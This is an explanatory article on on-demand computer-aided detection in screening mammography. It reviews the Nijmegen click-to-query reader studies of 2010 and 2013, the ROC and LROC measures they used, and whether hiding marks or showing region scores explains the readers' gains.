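# On-demand computer-aided detection in mammography and radiology

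## Why marks on medical images might be hidden until the reader asks

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that finds and rates suspicious regions on medical images. It is best known for its use in breast cancer screening, where radiologists examine X-rays of women who have no symptoms. CAD usually marks suspicious regions whether or not the radiologist wants to see them. In on-demand CAD, which most papers call interactive CAD, the marks stay hidden until the reader clicks on a region that looks suspicious. This click, called a query, shows only whether the software has a result for that region. Readers therefore get no warning about regions they overlook, but hiding the marks is meant to help them better judge the ones they notice.

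### Reading a screening mammogram

A standard screening examination consists of four X-ray images, two of each breast from different angles. One or two radiologists inspect them and recall the woman for further tests if something looks suspicious, as *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning* describes. Under European guidelines, two radiologists should read the images independently, according to *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* (Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2012). The radiologists look for masses, tiny specks of calcium (microcalcifications) and tissue that looks pulled out of shape. Some cancers are visible from only one angle, so they are easy to dismiss as overlapping normal tissue.

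Fewer than 1% of screening examinations contain a cancer, and readers miss some of those. Birdwell, Ikeda and colleagues (2001) reviewed the earlier mammograms of 427 women with breast cancer and found a lesion visible in retrospect in 286 (*Mammographic characteristics of 115 missed cancers later detected with screening mammography*). Hindsight inflates that figure. Reviewers who look at earlier images without knowing the outcome find only 20–30% of the cancers that the original readers passed as normal.

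### What the software computes

CAD first picks out candidate regions, places whose shape, density or texture resembles that of a lesion. It then gives each one a region score, which rates how suspicious it is. Only regions that score above a threshold are marked for the reader. A mark on a place without cancer is a false mark. Some systems also give an examination score, which rates the whole examination without pointing to a location.

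Suppose the software finds eight candidate regions in a batch of examinations. Three are cancers, with scores of 91, 66 and 41. The other five are harmless and score 78, 52, 47, 30 and 22.

| Threshold | Cancers marked (of 3) | False marks |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | 0 |
| 60 | 2 | 1 |
| 40 | 3 | 3 |
| 20 | 3 | 5 |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 40 finds two more cancers but also adds three false marks. Lowering it further adds only false marks.

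Real systems involve the same trade-off on a larger scale. In *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, Samulski, Hupse and colleagues (2010) ran a commercial program at a threshold that gave two false marks per normal image. In 120 examinations, it marked 33 of 40 cancers from at least one angle and 546 places without cancer. Clinics often run CAD for masses at about 0.5 false marks per image. The researchers chose a lower threshold because they expected readers to tolerate more false marks if each mark stayed hidden until the reader clicked on its location.

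### Two ways to miss a cancer

A radiologist can miss a visible cancer through oversight, never noticing the lesion, or through an interpretation error, noticing it but judging it harmless. *Why we still miss breast cancers* (Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues, 2026) describes cases that illustrate the difference. On a busy day, one radiologist missed a faint asymmetry on a mammogram and read the image as normal. CAD later flagged the asymmetry, which proved to be an invasive cancer. In another woman, a radiologist saw a scatter of calcifications in 2015 and called them benign. Five years later a colleague found them suspicious, and a biopsy showed early cancer confined to the milk ducts.

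Developers designed CAD to display marks automatically because they expected radiologists to act on overlooked lesions once a mark drew attention to them. But Samulski and colleagues point out that readers still miss many significant lesions that CAD marks. A mark that only shows a location is of little use to a radiologist who has already looked there and made a decision. On-demand CAD is a response to that problem. *An interactive computer aided decision support system for detection of masses* (Karssemeijer, Hupse and colleagues, 2008) describes a click-to-query workstation whose stated aim was to help with decisions "rather than avoiding oversight errors".

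An earlier experiment had suggested that such help was possible even from mediocre software. Karssemeijer (2006) compared a commercial CAD system with 15 readers who had each read 500 mammograms. The software alone did worse than every reader. But when Karssemeijer combined its region scores with the readers' ratings, using only the places the readers had reported, the combination did better than the readers alone. Both results are possible because many of the software's false marks fall where no radiologist would suspect anything, and those marks do no harm if the software's scores count only where a radiologist already has a suspicion.

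How much on-demand CAD could achieve depends on how many misses are interpretation errors, and researchers disagree about that. The classic evidence comes from Kundel, Nodine and their colleagues, who tracked clinicians' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules. According to Wu and Wolfe's summary in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (2019), the clinician's eyes never landed on the nodule in about 30% of misses and landed only briefly in about 25%. In the remaining 45%, the clinician looked at the nodule long or repeatedly but did not report it. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* puts the line between a brief and a long look at 600 milliseconds. It counts brief looks as interpretive failures, which brings the total for such failures to 70%. If a brief look instead means that the clinician never noticed the nodule, 55%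 of misses are oversights and 45% are interpretation errors.

Other evidence suggests that oversight causes more misses than misinterpretation. Chen, Dong and Gale (2014), in *Are abnormalities missed in the PERFORMS self-assessment scheme*, analysed three rounds of a British test in which about 700 readers each assessed 120 difficult cases. Readers missed 16% of the malignant cases, reporting 11.45% as normal and 4.12% as benign, and the analysis attributed most of the misses to features the readers had not seen. A "normal" report is weaker evidence of oversight than a gaze recording, because the reader may have looked at the feature and not found it suspicious. Across radiology, *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* puts perceptual errors at 60–80% of errors. Samulski and colleagues, by contrast, cite studies in which interpretation errors are more common. If the higher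 estimates of oversight hold for screening mammography, on-demand CAD addresses the less common type of error.

### Marks from the start, after a first look, or on query

The three ways of presenting CAD results differ in what the reader knows when first forming a judgment.

If marks appear from the start, the reader never sees the image without the software's output. A false mark can draw the reader's eyes to the wrong place, and an area without marks may look safer than it is. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes laboratory searches in which people missed far more targets when the mark was in the wrong place or absent. Anchoring is this tendency to shift one's judgment towards the software's output, whether or not the output is correct.

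In a second arrangement, readers see the marks only after examining the image without them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires this order, according to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*. Readers base their first judgment on the image alone, although they know that marks will follow. Once the marks appear, readers check each one and may add findings, but they must not drop a finding because CAD failed to mark it. In one study, radiologists dismissed 97.4% of the marks.

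With on-demand CAD, the reader also starts from the image alone, and this holds separately for every region. When readers first notice a shadow, they don't know the software's result there. Querying it gives either a mark with its region score or an empty query, which means the software has no mark at that place. Either result can affect the verdict. A high score supports recall, a low score supports leaving the shadow alone, and an empty query is mild evidence that the region is harmless. That evidence is stronger when the threshold is low, because the software then marks more of the cancers. The drawback is that the reader never sees the software's mark on a cancer that doesn't arouse suspicion. Such a cancer remains an unqueried lesion. Some experiments use a coarser version in which a single request shows all the marks on the image.

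### How studies measure readers

Most of the evidence on these designs comes from reader studies. Researchers collect examinations with known outcomes, have several people read them with and without CAD, and compare the results. Sensitivity is the share of examinations with cancer that the reader recalls, and specificity is the share without cancer that the reader passes as normal. In screening practice, average sensitivity is between 77% and 87% and average specificity is between 89% and 97%, but individual radiologists vary widely.

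A reader can always raise sensitivity by recalling more women, so either sensitivity or the recall rate can mislead on its own. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reports a study in which 19 radiologists read 120 examinations, 31 of them from women whose cancers were found between screening rounds. When the CAD marks were displayed, the radiologists' sensitivity rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, but the share of women without cancer whom they recalled also rose, from 16.9% to 23.9%. These figures don't show whether the marks helped the radiologists tell cancer from normal tissue or only made them more willing to recall women.

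The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve distinguishes between the two possibilities. Readers give each examination a suspicion score, for instance from 0 to 100, and researchers apply a series of cut-offs to the scores. Each cut-off yields a sensitivity and a false-positive fraction, which is the share of cancer-free examinations the reader would recall (one minus specificity). Plotting sensitivity against the false-positive fraction gives the curve. A reader who only becomes more willing to recall patients moves along the same curve, while one who gets better at telling examinations with cancer from those without moves to a higher curve. The area under the curve is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

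An ordinary ROC curve counts the recall of a patient with cancer as correct even if the reader was worried about a harmless shadow in the left breast and the cancer is in the right. The localization ROC (LROC) curve counts a cancer as found only if the reader also marked the correct place, which Samulski and colleagues defined as within 2 centimetres of the cancer.

Much of either curve describes readers who recall far more women than any screening programme would accept. Researchers therefore often use a partial area, taken over low false-positive fractions only. If L(f) is the fraction of cancers correctly located at false-positive fraction f, the average height of the LROC curve up to a limit b is

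(1/b) ∫₀ᵇ L(f) df.

With b = 0.1, a value of 0.30 means the reader correctly locates an average of 30% of the cancers over all cut-offs that recall at most a tenth of the healthy women. Values computed with different limits are not comparable, since the curve rises with f.

### Why test sets contain so many cancers

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports 3,159 breast cancers in 625,625 American screening examinations, about five per thousand. At that rate, a study that needed 40 cancers would have to include about 7,900 examinations, and each reader would have to read all of them at least twice. Reader studies avoid this by raising the prevalence, the share of examinations that contain a cancer. Samulski and colleagues used a set in which one in three examinations contained a cancer.

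The share of marks that are correct depends on how common cancer is among the examinations. If software marks 80% of cancers and places two false marks on each four-image examination, it will produce four correct marks and 2,000 false ones in a thousand examinations with five cancers, so about 0.2% of its marks will be correct. If a third of the examinations contain cancer, about 12% will be correct. A radiologist who learns to take marks seriously in a study with that many cancers would have good reason to ignore them in the clinic.

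People also miss more targets when targets are rare. Kunar recounts a laboratory experiment in which searchers missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did. One explanation of this low-prevalence effect is that people who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and demand more evidence before they report a target. Eye tracking supports the first part of this explanation, since searchers make fewer eye movements and more often fail to look at the target when targets are rare. The effect also occurs in the clinic. When researchers slipped a mammogram with a known cancer into routine reading, trained readers missed it 30% of the time.

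On-demand CAD cannot prevent the oversights that occur when readers stop searching early, because readers do not query regions they have not noticed. It might correct some interpretation errors, which occur when readers demand more evidence before reporting a finding, by giving them a score for the region they query. A reader study with a high proportion of cancers could therefore overstate or understate the benefit in screening, where cancer is rare, depending on which of these two effects is stronger.

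### The record of older CAD in American practice

The FDA approved CAD for mammography in 1998, based largely on tests with selected mammograms. In 2001, American radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used CAD for 74% of screening mammograms among Medicare patients.

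Large studies of everyday practice found little benefit from CAD. An analysis summarised in NEJM covered 1.6 million mammograms taken between 1998 and 2006 at 90 centres, 25 of which used CAD. At the centres that adopted it, specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4% and recalls rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, while sensitivity did not change. Lehman and colleagues examined digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per thousand examinations both with and without CAD. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and the partial area under the ROC curve was 0.84 with CAD and 0.88 without. Among 107 radiologists who worked both ways, sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without. These comparisons were observational, and the researchers urged caution about the last one, which was a subgroup analysis.

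Researchers calculated that even if CAD raised sensitivity by a fifth, the most optimistic estimate, it would reveal about one extra cancer per thousand women. The radiologist would have to pick out that one correct mark from among 2,000 to 4,000 false ones.

This evidence comes from older software that displayed marks, so it counts against that way of using CAD more than against the region scores themselves. A British trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), instead tested whether one reader with CAD could match two readers without it. It randomly assigned 31,057 women. Samulski and colleagues describe its results as positive and suggest this may be because the software drew larger marks where it computed a higher likelihood of cancer, which gave readers a rating to weigh as well as a place to look.

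## The first click-to-query workstation and its 2010 reader study

Researchers at Radboud University Nijmegen Medical Centre in the Netherlands built the click-to-query workstation and began testing it in 2008. Samulski and colleagues published the full experiment in 2010. Nine people read the same 120 mammograms with and without the software. At low false-positive rates, they located more cancers with it, though radiologists gained much less than the other readers. The experiment did not test reading with displayed marks, which the group first compared with querying in 2013.

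### What happened when a reader clicked

Before a reading session, a server ran a commercial CAD program, ImageChecker 8.0, on every mammogram and sent the results to the workstation, which kept them hidden. The reader saw the woman's current mammogram in the lower row of the screen and her previous one above it, and had the usual tools for zooming and adjusting contrast.

The reader clicked on a place that looked suspicious. If the software had stored a region there, the workstation drew the region's outline and showed its region score; otherwise, it drew no outline. The outline was red for a highly suspicious region and shaded towards yellow for a less suspicious one. The workstation had no command for showing all the marks at once, and the reader could report a finding whatever the software's result.

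The numbers on the screen may have been harder to use than the colours. According to a caption in the article, a CAD score close to zero meant a high probability of cancer. Readers rated their own findings on an opposite scale from 0 to 100, so they had to keep both scales in mind or rely on the colour.

### Why the software stored so many false marks

The Nijmegen group's threshold gave two false marks per normal image, compared with about 0.5 in clinics that display the marks. Displayed marks must be few because the reader has to check and dismiss each one. Hidden marks can be more numerous because readers leave many of them unopened, and a mark on an area the reader already finds suspicious is less of a nuisance than an unrequested mark on plainly normal tissue.

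A lower threshold also leaves fewer cancers without a stored region. AuntMinnie's *CAD mass markers aid in reduction of mammographic interpretation errors* reported in 2003 that an older version of ImageChecker found 62% of cancers on screening mammograms at a false-positive rate of 0.5. In the 2010 experiment, the newer version had a region for 33 of the 40 cancers, or 82.5%. The software and the mammograms both differed, so the threshold may not account for the whole improvement.

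The workstation showed marks only at locations readers chose to query, but the average reader still opened 272 false regions across the 120 examinations, which contained roughly 290 images. That is about 0.9 false marks per image, nearly twice as many as a conventional system would have displayed.

### Nine readers and 120 examinations

Four of the readers were certified screening radiologists, and the other five were non-radiologists with experience in reading mammograms. The examinations came from the Dutch screening programme, and 80 were free of cancer. The other 40 each contained a malignant mass that the original screening readers had missed, although it was visible in retrospect. The researchers chose missed cancers to give the experiment the best chance of revealing an effect, since readers would find obvious cancers with or without help. They left out examinations that contained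 only microcalcifications. Most examinations showed each breast from one angle, and 25 included a second view.

Every reader read every examination twice, once with CAD and once without, in two batches of 60. In the first session of a batch, the reader had CAD for 30 examinations, and in the second session for the other 30. If a reader remembered an image from the first session, that would help readings with CAD about as often as readings without it. The researchers also shuffled the order of the examinations.

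The readers knew roughly what share of the examinations contained a cancer. They had to look only for masses and distorted tissue, mark the location of each finding and score it. They were asked to report at least one finding per examination unless the images were so obviously normal that there was nothing reasonable to mark. A reported finding could therefore have a score far too low to justify recalling the woman.

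### A gain of ten points, mostly among non-radiologists

The main measure was the average height of the LROC curve at false-positive fractions up to 10%. The last column below shows the results of combining the readers' scores with the software's using a simple formula.

| Reader | Without CAD (%) | On-demand CAD (%) | Combined by formula (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-radiologist 1 | 41.1 | 51.3 | 43.3 |
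| Non-radiologist 2 | 35.3 | 51.5 | 41.7 |
| Non-radiologist 3 | 16.0 | 25.9 | 26.3 |
| Non-radiologist 4 | 15.4 | 25.2 | 27.4 |
| Non-radiologist 5 | 18.3 | 41.9 | 26.7 |
| Radiologist 6 | 24.3 | 32.3 | 33.6 |
| Radiologist 7 | 24.8 | 28.8 | 30.2 |
| Radiologist 8 | 30.2 | 25.7 | 37.0 |
| Radiologist 9 | 20.2 | 30.4 | 30.0 |
| Average, non-radiologists | 25.2 | 39.2 | 33.0 |
| Average, radiologists | 24.9 | 29.3 | 32.7 |
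| Average, all readers | 25.1 | 34.8 | 32.9 |

With on-demand CAD, the average rose from 25.1% to 34.8%, or from about ten of the 40 cancers to about fourteen. Eight of the nine readers improved, while radiologist 8 fell by 4.5 points, the second-smallest change. The researchers reported a p-value of 0.012 from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the nine changes by size and adds up the ranks of the declines. Here that sum is 2. If CAD made no difference, each change would be as likely to be a decline as an improvement. Only three of the 512 possible patterns of improvements and declines give a sum of 2 or less. Adding the three equally lopsided patterns in the other direction gives 6/512, or 0.012.

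This calculation treats the readers as a sample but the 40 cancers as fixed. A different 40 cancers might have produced a larger or smaller gain, and the p-value does not account for that uncertainty. The test also cannot establish a benefit for the radiologists alone, because with four readers the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/16, or 0.125, even if all four improve.

The radiologists gained 4.4 points on average and the non-radiologists 14. Practice may explain part of the difference, since the non-radiologists each worked through 60 training cases, while the radiologists had time for only 10 to 30. Karssemeijer raised this point when presenting early results at a 2008 congress, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Interactive use of mammo CAD may improve mass detection*. Samulski and colleagues likewise suggest that radiologist 8 had too little training to learn how much weight to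 give the scores.

The two groups' nearly identical results without CAD are surprising, since the radiologists read screening mammograms professionally. The choice of cancers may have put the radiologists at a disadvantage, because screening readers had already missed every cancer in the set, which left out those that professional experience had helped find. Readers also had no microcalcifications to find and usually had no second view. The radiologists' gain of 4.4 points is more relevant to screening practice than the other group's gain, but it is also less certain.

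On-demand CAD added little reading time. Readers spent an average of 84.7 seconds on an examination without it and 85.9 seconds with it, after the researchers excluded readings longer than five minutes as probable interruptions. The difference across all readers was not statistically significant, but the radiologists' average rose from 70.0 to 72.8 seconds, a statistically significant increase. The effect varied by reader. Radiologist 7 took 13 seconds longer with CAD, and non-radiologist 2 took almost 17 seconds less.

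Earlier reports from the group gave similar results. In a 2008 workshop paper, Karssemeijer and colleagues reported a significant improvement among six readers who each read 60 examinations. Later that year, Karssemeijer, Samulski and Kallenberg reported a rise from 27.1% to 36.9% among seven readers in *Effectiveness of an Interactive CAD System for Mammographic Mass Detection*. The two radiologists in that group improved from 27.4% to 32.7%. These reports look like stages of one growing experiment, with the same kind of cases and a similar mix of readers, so they probably add little independent confirmation. The Dutch Cancer Society funded the 2010 study. In 2008 Karssemeijer declared a research grant from Hologic, which made ImageChecker.

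### What a formula could do with the same scores

The workstation grew out of calculations like the one Karssemeijer used in 2006, which combine readers' ratings with region scores after the reading is over. In 2003, Karssemeijer, Otten and colleagues had already tried this on the findings of ten radiologists in *Computer-aided detection versus independent double reading of masses on mammograms*. On mammograms with visible masses, the radiologists' average sensitivity at false-positive rates below 10% was 39.4%. Adding the software's scores raised it by 7.0 percentage points, while combining the scores of two radiologists instead raised it by 10.5.

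Samulski and colleagues applied the same method, which they call independent combination, to their own readers. If r is the reader's score for a finding and c is the software's score for that place, the combined score is a weighted average:

s = w·r + (1 − w)·c.

Here w is the weight given to the reader, and a higher c means greater suspicion. If the software had no region at the finding, c is zero. If it had a region in both views, c is the higher of the two scores.

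Suppose a reader scores a harmless shadow 60 and a cancer 50. Any cut-off low enough to recall the woman with the cancer also recalls the healthy woman with the shadow. The software has no region at the shadow, which counts as 0, and scores the cancer 70. Averaging the reader's and software's scores gives 30 for the shadow and 60 for the cancer, so a cut-off of 50 recalls only the woman with the cancer.

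The formula raised the average from 25.1% to 32.9% and improved every reader's result, including radiologist 8's. This 7.8-point gain was about four-fifths of what the readers achieved by querying the software themselves. The formula cannot add a lesion that the reader failed to report, so all of its gain came from ranking reported findings better. Better judgment of lesions that readers had already noticed could therefore explain most of the benefit of on-demand CAD.

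The two groups of readers also differed in how the workstation compared with the formula. The radiologists averaged 32.7% under the formula but only 29.3% with the workstation. Most of that shortfall came from radiologist 8, who reached 37.0% under the formula and 25.7% with the workstation. The non-radiologists averaged 33.0% under the formula and 39.2% with the workstation, because three of the five did much better with it. Those three may have weighed the scores better than a fixed average does. They may also have reported new lesions after clicking on them, which the formula could not do. Or their gains may be due to chance, because the difference between the formula and the workstation was not statistically significant across all nine readers.

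The researchers built a workstation instead of using the formula because they doubted that clinics would accept automatic adjustment of radiologists' scores. With querying, readers decide how to combine the software's output with their own judgment. However, they have to learn how far to trust the software, and they may misjudge this.

### Which regions the readers opened

The software stored 587 regions, of which 41 lay on cancers and 546 were false. The workstation recorded every click, and the researchers counted a region as queried if the click fell inside it or within half a centimetre of its centre. These are the average results per reader:

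| | Non-radiologists | Radiologists | All readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| False regions opened (of 546) | 296.4 | 241.0 | 271.8 |
| True regions opened (of 41) | 34.4 | 31.8 | 33.2 |
| True regions reported without a query | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| True regions neither queried nor reported | 3.8 | 6.5 | 5.0 |

Readers opened 81% of the true regions and about half of the false ones. Their own suspicion therefore filtered out many false marks but relatively few true ones. False regions were so numerous, however, that they still made up 89% of those opened, so readers also needed the region scores to tell cancers from harmless shadows.

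Samulski and colleagues attribute the benefit of on-demand CAD entirely to better interpretation, because the software never showed a mark that the reader had not requested. This assumes that readers clicked only on places they had already noticed and found doubtful, but some clicked far more freely. Non-radiologist 4 opened 500 of the 587 regions and radiologist 9 opened 444, while radiologist 6 opened just 176. Readers who click on nearly everything can use the queries to search. When a click on an unremarkable patch brings up a red outline, they look again at tissue they had not suspected.

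*Analysis of Observer Performance Based on Probing Patterns in an Interactive CAD* (Karssemeijer, Samulski and colleagues, 2008) also points to frequent clicking. Its seven readers clicked on an average of 13.6 places per examination, and the two radiologists among them averaged 9.9. In the 2010 study, the average reader opened only about 2.5 regions per examination. If the clicking rate was similar, most clicks revealed no new region on the current mammogram and were instead empty queries, repeat visits or clicks on the older mammogram, for which the software also had results.

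Other records suggest that searching by click was not the main source of the gain. *Analysis of probed regions in an interactive CAD system for the detection* (Samulski, Hupse and colleagues, 2009) examined the order in which ten readers clicked on regions in 60 examinations. Of the cancers that readers correctly reported, 74.6% were the first place the reader clicked, and 93.2% were among the first five. In most of these cases, the reader had noticed the cancer before the software gave any result. The 2010 article describes one invasive cancer that seven of the nine readers located both with and without CAD, but rated substantially more suspicious with CAD. An eighth reader located it only with CAD, and the ninth gave it a slightly lower rating with CAD. For this cancer, at least, the software mostly changed how suspicious readers considered a lesion they could find unaided.

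### How many cancers the readers overlooked

On average, readers neither queried nor reported five of the 41 true regions (12.2%). Samulski and colleagues infer that readers overlooked at most this share of the cancers. They use the figure to explain why on-demand CAD worked, reasoning that if oversights are rare, helping readers judge what they see matters more than warning them about what they missed.

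The figure counts regions rather than cancers, so it is not a true maximum. The 41 true regions belonged to 33 cancers, because eight cancers had a region in each of two views. A reader could query such a cancer in one view and leave its region in the other view unopened, so five unopened regions could mean fewer than five unqueried cancers. The other seven cancers had no region. Clicking on one of them produced an empty query, so the count of opened regions does not show whether readers clicked on them. If readers overlooked all seven, as well as five different cancers with unopened regions, they overlooked 12 of the 40 cancers, or 30%. For the radiologists, who left 6.5 true regions unqueried and unreported, the same calculation gives 34%.

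The group's earlier analysis avoids this problem because it counted clicks on cancers whether or not the software had a region there. The seven readers clicked on 80.8% of the cancers. They may have reported some of the other 19.2% without a query because those cancers were obvious. In the 2010 study, readers reported about 7% of the true regions without a query. If readers in the earlier analysis did the same for 7% of the cancers, they neither clicked on nor reported about 12%. This may be a fair estimate of the share of cancers they passed over, but it is not an upper limit.

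Whether oversight or misinterpretation caused most of the misses depends on what counts as a miss. The seven readers reported 68.8% of the cancers at any score and missed the other 31.2%. Cancers without a click could account for up to 19.2 of those percentage points, more than half. A stricter standard counts a cancer as found only if the reader located it correctly at a cut-off that recalled 10% of the healthy women. By that standard, readers found 46% of the cancers and missed 54%, and cancers without a click could account for at most 36% of the misses. Karssemeijer and colleagues used the stricter standard and concluded that most misses came from interpretation. That standard is more relevant to screening, where a finding with a very low score leads to no action, but it also counts every cancer reported with too little confidence as misread.

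The researchers proposed click records as an alternative to eye tracking. Clicks are much easier to collect, but a missing click is ambiguous because the reader may have overlooked the lesion or may have noticed it and felt sure it was harmless. The radiologists opened fewer false regions than the non-radiologists, which Samulski and colleagues read as a possible sign of confidence. Confidence could also explain why the radiologists left more true regions unopened. If so, some of those misses were interpretation errors that on-demand CAD failed to correct because the readers had no doubts that would prompt them to click. The researchers proposed extending the system to display the most suspicious unopened regions at the end of the reading, which would at least bring such lesions back to the reader's attention.

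The laboratory setting may also partly explain the low rate of oversight. The original screening readers had reported none of these 40 cancers, yet the readers in the experiment clicked on most of them. The original readers may have seen many of the lesions and judged them harmless, as the Nijmegen group's account implies. But the readers in the experiment also knew that about a third of the examinations contained a cancer and that every cancer was a mass or a distortion, and they had no time limit. Given the low-prevalence effect, they probably searched more thoroughly than they would in routine screening. Samulski and colleagues acknowledge that the artificial balance of cases may have affected their readers' alertness, and write that only a large randomized trial in routine screening could establish the effect on sensitivity and recall rates.

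## The 2013 comparison of hidden and displayed marks

In 2013 the Nijmegen group published the comparison missing from its 2010 study. Twelve readers read the same mammograms once with on-demand CAD and once with displayed marks. On-demand CAD improved their performance, while displayed marks had no effect. But a query also showed the reader a region score, whereas the displayed marks were plain outlines, so the scores alone might account for the result.

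### Twelve readers and 200 examinations

Hupse, Samulski and colleagues (2013), in *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography*, recruited nine certified screening radiologists and three residents trained in breast imaging. Their results are more relevant to screening than those of 2010, when more than half of the readers were not radiologists. Every reader read the same 200 digital examinations twice:

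| Type of examination | Number |
|---|---|
| Cancer that screening readers had found | 63 |
| Cancer that screening readers had missed | 17 |
| No cancer, but screening readers had recalled the woman | 20 |
| Normal | 100 |

The examinations came from a digital screening pilot project that ran from 2003 to 2008, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts*. This time the group used its own software, which it had trained to detect masses and distorted tissue. The training set contained 11,793 digitized film mammograms with 1,853 malignant mass regions. The researchers excluded microcalcification cases.

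In the displayed-marks session, readers first examined the images without help, marked the location of each finding and scored it. They then switched on the CAD marks, looked again and recorded their findings a second time. The session therefore produced two results for each reader, one unaided and one with displayed marks. The marks outlined every region that scored above a threshold but did not show how far above it a region was.

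In the on-demand session, the program matched regions between the two standard views of a breast. When the reader clicked on a lesion in one view, the program showed its results in both, so the reader could see that it had found the same lesion in each.

### A gain of five points

Hupse and colleagues measured performance by the average height of the LROC curve at false-positive fractions up to 20%. The readers averaged 0.57 both without CAD and with the marks displayed, and 0.62 with on-demand CAD. This means they correctly located about 46 of the 80 cancers without CAD and about 50 with on-demand CAD, averaged over all cut-offs that recalled at most a fifth of the women without cancer. The 2010 values were far lower, but that study stopped at a false-positive fraction of 10% and used only cancers that screening had missed.

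Karssemeijer, Hupse and colleagues had presented results from eight of the readers at a radiology congress in 2011, in *Concurrent Interactive Use of CAD for Detection of Masses in Mammograms*. At false-positive fractions below 15%, average sensitivity was 49.8% without CAD, 49.7% with displayed marks and 57.7% with on-demand CAD. The gain from on-demand CAD was about eight percentage points with eight readers and five with twelve. The change in the false-positive interval may explain some of the difference, and the four radiologists who joined later may have gained less than the others. The two reports amount to one experiment because they share most of their readers and the same mix of examinations.

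The published P value of .009 is for on-demand CAD versus unaided reading. Hupse and colleagues' abstract gives no P value for on-demand CAD versus displayed marks, the comparison that matters most for choosing between the designs. Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman (2020), in *Suspicious minds*, describe that difference as significant too, but give no P value.

A significant gain with one design and none with another does not normally show that the designs differ. For example, if one design gained five points and the other three, with an uncertainty of two points on each, only the first gain would be significant, yet the two designs might be equally good. The inference is safer here because the unaided and displayed-marks results came from the same session and had nearly the same average. If individual readers' results also barely changed when the marks appeared, comparing on-demand CAD with displayed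 marks would be almost the same calculation as comparing it with unaided reading, and would give a similar P value.

### What "67 of 80" and "73 of 80" mean

AuntMinnieEurope reported a larger difference between the designs, with readers having a sensitivity of 84% with displayed marks (67 of 80 cancers) and 91% with on-demand CAD (73 of 80). These figures are more likely the share of cancers that the software had marked at the threshold used in each session.

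One reason is that both figures, 67 and 73 of 80, are whole numbers of cancers. Twelve readers looking at 80 cancers make 960 attempts in each session, so their average would be exactly 67 only if they found 804 in total, and exactly 73 only if they found 876. Both could happen, or a journalist could have rounded the averages. But software gives one fixed result for each cancer at a given threshold, so its total should be a whole number.

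The percentages are also high for these readers. In *Standalone computer-aided detection compared to radiologists' performance*, Hupse, Samulski and colleagues (2013) analysed apparently the same unaided readings, in which nine certified radiologists and three residents read 200 examinations. At a cut-off that recalled 20% of the women without cancer, the certified radiologists found 73.6% of the cancers. Displayed marks did not improve on unaided reading, so a sensitivity of 84% with those marks would require a much looser cut-off. Readers could perhaps reach 84% if every finding counted, including those they scored as almost certainly harmless, but that would be an odd way to summarize a study designed around low false-positive fractions.

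By contrast, 84% and 91% would be unremarkable as figures for the software. In 2010 the group's workstation had a stored region for 82.5% of the cancers in a harder set of cases. The difference between the two percentages would also make sense if the researchers lowered the threshold for the on-demand session, which they could do because the marks were hidden.

On this reading, the seven-point rise came from how the researchers chose to set up the software, and the readers themselves improved by five points on the LROC measure. The thresholds would then be another difference between the sessions, since six cancers had a region that readers could query in one session but no mark in the other.

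### Hiding and scoring changed together

A reader can see marks or have to ask for them, and in either case the marks can come with or without scores. That makes four possible designs, of which Hupse and colleagues tested two:

| | With region scores | Without region scores |
|---|---|---|
| Marks hidden until the reader queries | 0.62 | Not tested |
| Marks displayed after a first look | Not tested | 0.57 |

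The results differ by 0.05, but the effect of hiding the marks can't be separated from the effect of adding the scores, which could account for the whole difference.

Suppose a reader has noticed two shadows and finds them equally suspicious. One is a cancer that the software scores 85, and the other is harmless and scores 45. If both scores are above the threshold, plain outlines appear around both shadows. The reader may become more worried about each, but has no new reason to rate one as more suspicious than the other. If the scores are also shown, the reader can raise the rating of the cancer and lower that of the harmless shadow, which moves the LROC curve upwards. The scores would help just as much if they and the marks were visible without a click.

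The scores in this experiment were informative. In the standalone comparison, at a cut-off flagging 5% of the cancer-free examinations, the software detected 48.7% of the cancers, against 51.8% for the certified radiologists, a difference that was not statistically significant. Applied to 80 cancers and 120 cancer-free examinations, that cut-off would flag about 39 cancers and only six examinations without cancer. A reader who could see the scores would have good reason to take those 45 examinations seriously. A reader with plain outlines saw marks on 67 cancers, if the explanation above is correct, but had no way to tell the software's strongest findings from the many marks that only just passed the threshold.

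Hiding the marks also filters them, because readers open only the regions they choose. This filter was weak in 2010, when 89% of the regions that readers opened were false. That figure comes from a different program and different cases, but it suggests that readers would gain little from querying if each click produced only an outline.

Marks that show the probability of a target can work better than plain marks when both are displayed without a request. Du-Crow and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe in which non-experts searched for clusters of dots of a particular colour. Participants found more targets when the colour of each outline indicated the probability of a target than when it did not. The size of the effect may not carry over to mammography, because finding coloured dots is much simpler than judging a mass in breast tissue.

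The formula that the Nijmegen group applied in 2010 supports the same conclusion, since it produced most of the gain that querying did without showing readers any marks. But it used the scores only at places that readers had already reported. Displaying every mark with its score would also draw attention to high-scoring false marks elsewhere, and the formula's success does not show how readers would handle those.

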